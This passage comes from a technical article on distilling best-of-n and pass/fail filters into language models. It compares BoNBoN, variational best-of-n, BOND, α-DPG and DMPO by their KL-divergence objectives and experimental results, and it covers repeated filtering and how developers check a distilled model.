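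A more practical problem is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Training can reduce the loss by making both replies less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long replies. BoNBoN training prevents this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on winners. The fine-tuning loss gets a weight of 0.005 and the pair loss 0.995, which makes their contributions about equal.

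The experiments used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. At n = 8, the BoNBoN model won about 85% of its dialogue comparisons with the base model, close to the 88.9% that the formula gives for best-of-8. Models trained with IPO, or with DPO, which also learns from preference pairs, could match that win rate only by changing much more. In some cases, the average length of their replies nearly doubled. A reward model judged all the comparisons instead of people, so these win rates measure how well training reproduced the filter, and people might rate the replies differently.

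### Adding the reverse KL

The reverse KL from a model to best-of-n equals

KL(model, base) − (n − 1) × (average of ln u over the model's replies) − ln n

Minimising the KL divergence of the trained model from the best-of-n distribution is the same as reinforcement learning with ln u as the reward and a KL penalty of weight 1/(n − 1), where u is the reply's percentile among the base model's replies, written as a fraction. This reward mainly discourages bad replies, because it rises by 0.69 from the 10th to the 20th percentile but by only 0.12 from the 80th to the 90th. The developer has to estimate u for each reply by comparing its score with those of other replies drawn from the base model.

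Amini and colleagues train on this divergence alone and call the method *variational best-of-n*. They tested it on a GPT-2 model that continued film reviews, scoring each continuation by a classifier's probability that its sentiment was positive. They trained several versions with each method, varying n or the strength of the KL penalty, and looked for versions that no other trained model beat on both performance and KL divergence. Variational best-of-n produced 50% of these versions whether performance was measured by win rate or average reward, while BoNBoN training produced 4% by win rate and 7% by average reward. Running best-of-n itself still gave the best results.

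These shares are a rough measure because they depend on how many settings the researchers tried for each method. BoNBoN training also did far better in the paper that introduced it than in this one, so it is still unclear which of the two methods is better.

BOND, from Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted average of the forward and reverse KL, known as the *Jeffreys divergence*. Sessa and colleagues tested it on summaries of news articles, with T5 models and n = 8. Equal weights reduced both divergences and raised the average of ln u about as much as training on the reverse KL alone. Training on the forward KL alone raised it less. Fine-tuning on winners minimises the forward KL, so this result is consistent with that method's weak results.

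### Distilling a threshold filter

With a pass/fail verifier, the target is the base model restricted to correct answers. Kruszewski and colleagues train towards it with a method called α-DPG, in which a parameter α moves the objective from the forward KL (α = 0) to the reverse KL (as α approaches 1). The model draws its own replies during training, and each reply y gets the reward

(target(y)/model(y))^(1−α) − 1

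up to a maximum of 10. A failing reply has a target probability of zero, so its reward is −1. Suppose a correct reply has fallen to a tenth of its target probability. Its reward is 9 at α = 0 and 2.2 at α = 0.5, but only 0.002 at α = 0.999. A low α therefore restores neglected answers, while an α close to 1 gives all correct answers nearly the same reward, as ordinary pass/fail reinforcement learning does.

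At α = 0, the objective has the same ideal solution as fine-tuning on accepted replies. However, fine-tuning uses a fixed pool of draws from the base model, many of which fail, while α-DPG keeps drawing from a model that passes more and more often. α-DPG also needs the base model's acceptance rate on each prompt to compute the target probability. It estimates this rate from as few as four draws, and using 128 brought no clear improvement.

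A small example from the paper shows how α changes which model counts as better. The base model produces three possible outputs with almost equal probability, and the verifier rejects the second. The target probabilities are 50%, 0% and 50%.

| Candidate model | Divergence at α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% (the base model) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
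| 1%, 10%, 89% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 |

At α = 0, the unfiltered base model ranks best of the three, although it fails a third of the time, because it gives the two correct outputs equal probability. At α = 0.9 it ranks worst, below even a model that almost never produces one of the correct outputs.

#### The Lean experiment

The main test used Lean, a computer system that checks formal mathematical proofs. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek theorem prover. Kruszewski and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. In the table, *pass@1* is the average share of attempts that succeed, and *pass@256* is the share of problems with at least one success. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. GPG is a similar method.

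| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| GRPO trained to maximise pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

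GRPO made single attempts much more reliable but solved 11 fewer problems in total than the base model, 162 instead of 173. The base model had caught up with it by 16 attempts per problem. With α = 0.25 the model solved 177 problems. Its lead of four problems over the base model could easily be chance, but its lead of 15 over GRPO is harder to attribute to chance. Pass@256 also varied irregularly between neighbouring settings, from 84.5% at α = 0.95 to 86.0% at 0.96 and 81.5% at 0.97, so the experiment can't identify a best α.

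None of the distilled models comes close to the filter's success rate. They succeed on 62% to 72% of single attempts, while a threshold filter that could redraw up to 256 times would return a correct proof for about 86.5% of the problems using the base model alone. Running the filter on a distilled model can still take less compute, since a model that passes more often needs fewer redraws.

The results come from one task and one base model. The experiment also omits plain fine-tuning on accepted proofs, the simplest method, so it can't show how much α-DPG improves on it.

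### How reinforcement learning loses accepted replies

As explained earlier, the ideal solution of pass/fail reinforcement learning approaches the filtered distribution as β, the weight of the KL penalty, goes to zero. The objective therefore doesn't favour a narrow range of correct answers, but with a small β it only weakly penalises narrowing. Dropping half of the accepted replies, measured by probability, adds ln 2 to the model's KL divergence from the base model, which lowers the objective by β·ln 2. At β = 0.001, a gain of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate offsets this, while at β = 0.1 it takes 6.9 points. This fits the table above, in which GRPO with β = 0.1 kept its coverage but gained only 5.4 points in pass@1.

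The GRPO and GPG runs with the lowest coverage used no KL penalty. Without one, every mixture of correct answers scores equally well on the objective, and the mixture that training reaches depends on the path it takes. Suppose the base model gives proof A with probability 40%, proof B with 10% and failing replies with 50%. A threshold filter would return A 80% of the time and B 20%. If training instead adjusts a separate parameter for each of the three outcomes, always in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, each parameter changes in proportion to the current probability of its outcome. A therefore gains faster than B, although both are correct. A starts out 4 times as likely as B, and becomes about 10 times as likely when the pass rate reaches 90% and about 30 times as likely at 99%.

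A real language model uses the same parameters for all replies and learns from random samples, so the numbers would differ. Random sampling can make the loss worse, because a correct proof that doesn't appear in a batch gets no direct reinforcement from it. On one test problem, all 16 of the GRPO model's attempts were identical.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the narrowing to the reverse KL and proposes a method called DMPO. For each group of replies the model samples, DMPO computes target shares proportional to the exponential of each reply's reward. It adds a penalty to GRPO for the squared differences between these shares and the model's length-adjusted relative probabilities. On combinatorial problems such as route planning, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% on a measure of quality relative to near-optimal solutions, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On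 a version with images, DMPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%.

DMPO has a different target from threshold distillation, so the experiment doesn't test threshold distillation. With a pass/fail score, DMPO would give every correct reply in a group the same share. The filtered distribution would preserve the base model's ratios, so a correct proof that was four times as likely as another would remain so. DMPO also can't restore a reply that the model has stopped generating. The experiment measured the quality of solutions, and greater variety is only inferred from that. The results suggest that matching a distribution can help reinforcement learning find better answers, but they don't show that DMPO preserves the base model's proportions.

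### Repeating the filter

A developer can distil several times, filtering the outputs of each new model to train the next. The effect depends on the filter.

If the threshold is fixed and distillation is perfect, a second round changes nothing, because every reply from the first distilled model already passes. In practice, that model still produces some failing replies, and a second round can remove more of them. The second round also needs fewer draws, because more of the replies pass. But each round trains on a finite sample, so rare accepted replies can disappear and won't come back. In the extreme case, where each model exactly reproduces 16 accepted replies drawn from the previous one, the chance that two replies from the same model differ falls by a sixteenth per round on average, and by almost half in ten rounds.

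Repetition does have an effect if the score is random, as when a language model grades each reply afresh and sometimes gives the same reply a different score. Each round then makes a reply that passes 90% of the time less likely relative to one that always passes.

Best-of-n selection becomes stronger with each round of training. The best of n draws has a quantile rank of at most u with probability uⁿ. If the next round takes the best of n such winners, the probability becomes (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). After k rounds it is u^(n^k), the same as for best-of-n^k. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore match best-of-64, using 12 draws per training prompt instead of 64.

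Selection also compounds when the developer keeps the top share of each new model's outputs. The top half of the top half is the top quarter, so after k rounds of keeping the top half, only the top 1/2^k of the original outputs remains. Unlike with a fixed threshold, the developer sets a higher cut-off for each new model. The table assumes perfect distillation and gives the total KL divergence from the original model and the probability of the fault described earlier. Outputs with the fault score highest and make up 0.1% of the base model's draws.

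| Rounds | Fixed threshold, top half of the original | Top half of each new model | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 nats, 0.2% | 0.69 nats, 0.2% | 0.64 nats, 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.69 nats, 0.2% | 1.39 nats, 0.4% | 1.84 nats, 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.69 nats, 0.2% | 2.08 nats, 0.8% | 3.17 nats, 6.2% |
| 5 | 0.69 nats, 0.2% | 3.47 nats, 3.2% | 5.93 nats, 64% |

Each round of best-of-4 moves the distribution 0.64 nats from the previous model's. After three rounds, these steps sum to 1.9 nats, but the distribution is 3.17 nats from the original model's. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will underestimate the total change.

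Sessa and colleagues use this compounding on purpose. They repeatedly distil best-of-2 or best-of-4, and every 1,000 training steps they replace the reference model that generates the candidates. The reward kept rising in these runs but levelled off in runs with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16. The trade-off between ln u and KL divergence was essentially the same in both kinds of run.

J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, needs only three draws per prompt at each step, one from the model in training and two from the reference model. It fine-tunes the model in training on the better of the two reference replies. It also gives that model's own reply a reward of −ln 16 if the reply scores below both reference replies, and zero otherwise. A reply of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −ln 2, which equals ln u for u = 0.5. The reference model's weights are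 a moving average of the trained model's weights. On Gemma 7B, this gave the same reward as replacing the reference every 50 steps, with a lower KL divergence. J-BOND also had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

The developer doesn't have to choose n in advance, which Sessa and colleagues present as an advantage. But the effective n grows for as long as training continues. If the reward model has a fault like the one in the table, how often the fault appears depends on how long training runs, so the developer needs a separate measure of true quality to know when to stop.

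### Checking a distilled model

For a threshold filter, the forward KL splits into two parts that a developer can check separately. If a share ℓ of the distilled model's replies would fail the threshold, then

KL(filtered, model) = ln(1/(1 − ℓ)) + KL(filtered, model's accepted replies)

The first part depends only on how often the model still produces replies the filter would reject, and the second only on how well it preserves the relative probabilities of the replies the filter would accept.

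To measure leakage, the developer draws replies to prompts that weren't in the training data and runs the original filter on those replies. Showing with 95% confidence that leakage is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws with no failures. The prompts should include difficult ones, where the base model often fails. People or a more reliable checker still need to check the replies that pass, because the distilled model inherits the filter's mistakes.

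A developer who can't tolerate any leakage can keep running the filter on the distilled model's outputs. With 10% leakage, this takes 1.1 draws on average. It removes the first part of the divergence but not the second, because filtering can't restore accepted replies that the model no longer produces.

For best-of-n, a useful check on the distilled model is its win rate against fresh replies from the base model. Best-of-n itself wins n/(n + 1) of these comparisons, so a distilled model with win rate W has an effective n of W/(1 − W). The BoNBoN model trained to match best-of-8 won about 85% of the time, which corresponds to roughly best-of-6. Repeating the comparisons with human judges would show how much of the improvement is real.

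The developer should also compare the model's KL divergence from the base model with ln n − (n − 1)/n at the effective n. A much larger value means that training has changed things that the filter would have left alone. A value near the formula doesn't rule out such changes, because in the BoNBoN experiments reply length changed greatly without the estimated divergence showing it. The developer should test separately for rare harmful outputs, since the trained model, unlike best-of-n, can make an output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model.

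The earlier test of diversity among acceptable replies also works for a distilled model. For a threshold filter, equal numbers of accepted replies from the base and distilled models should contain the same effective number of meanings. For best-of-n, the developer should instead compare the distilled model's replies with actual best-of-n outputs.
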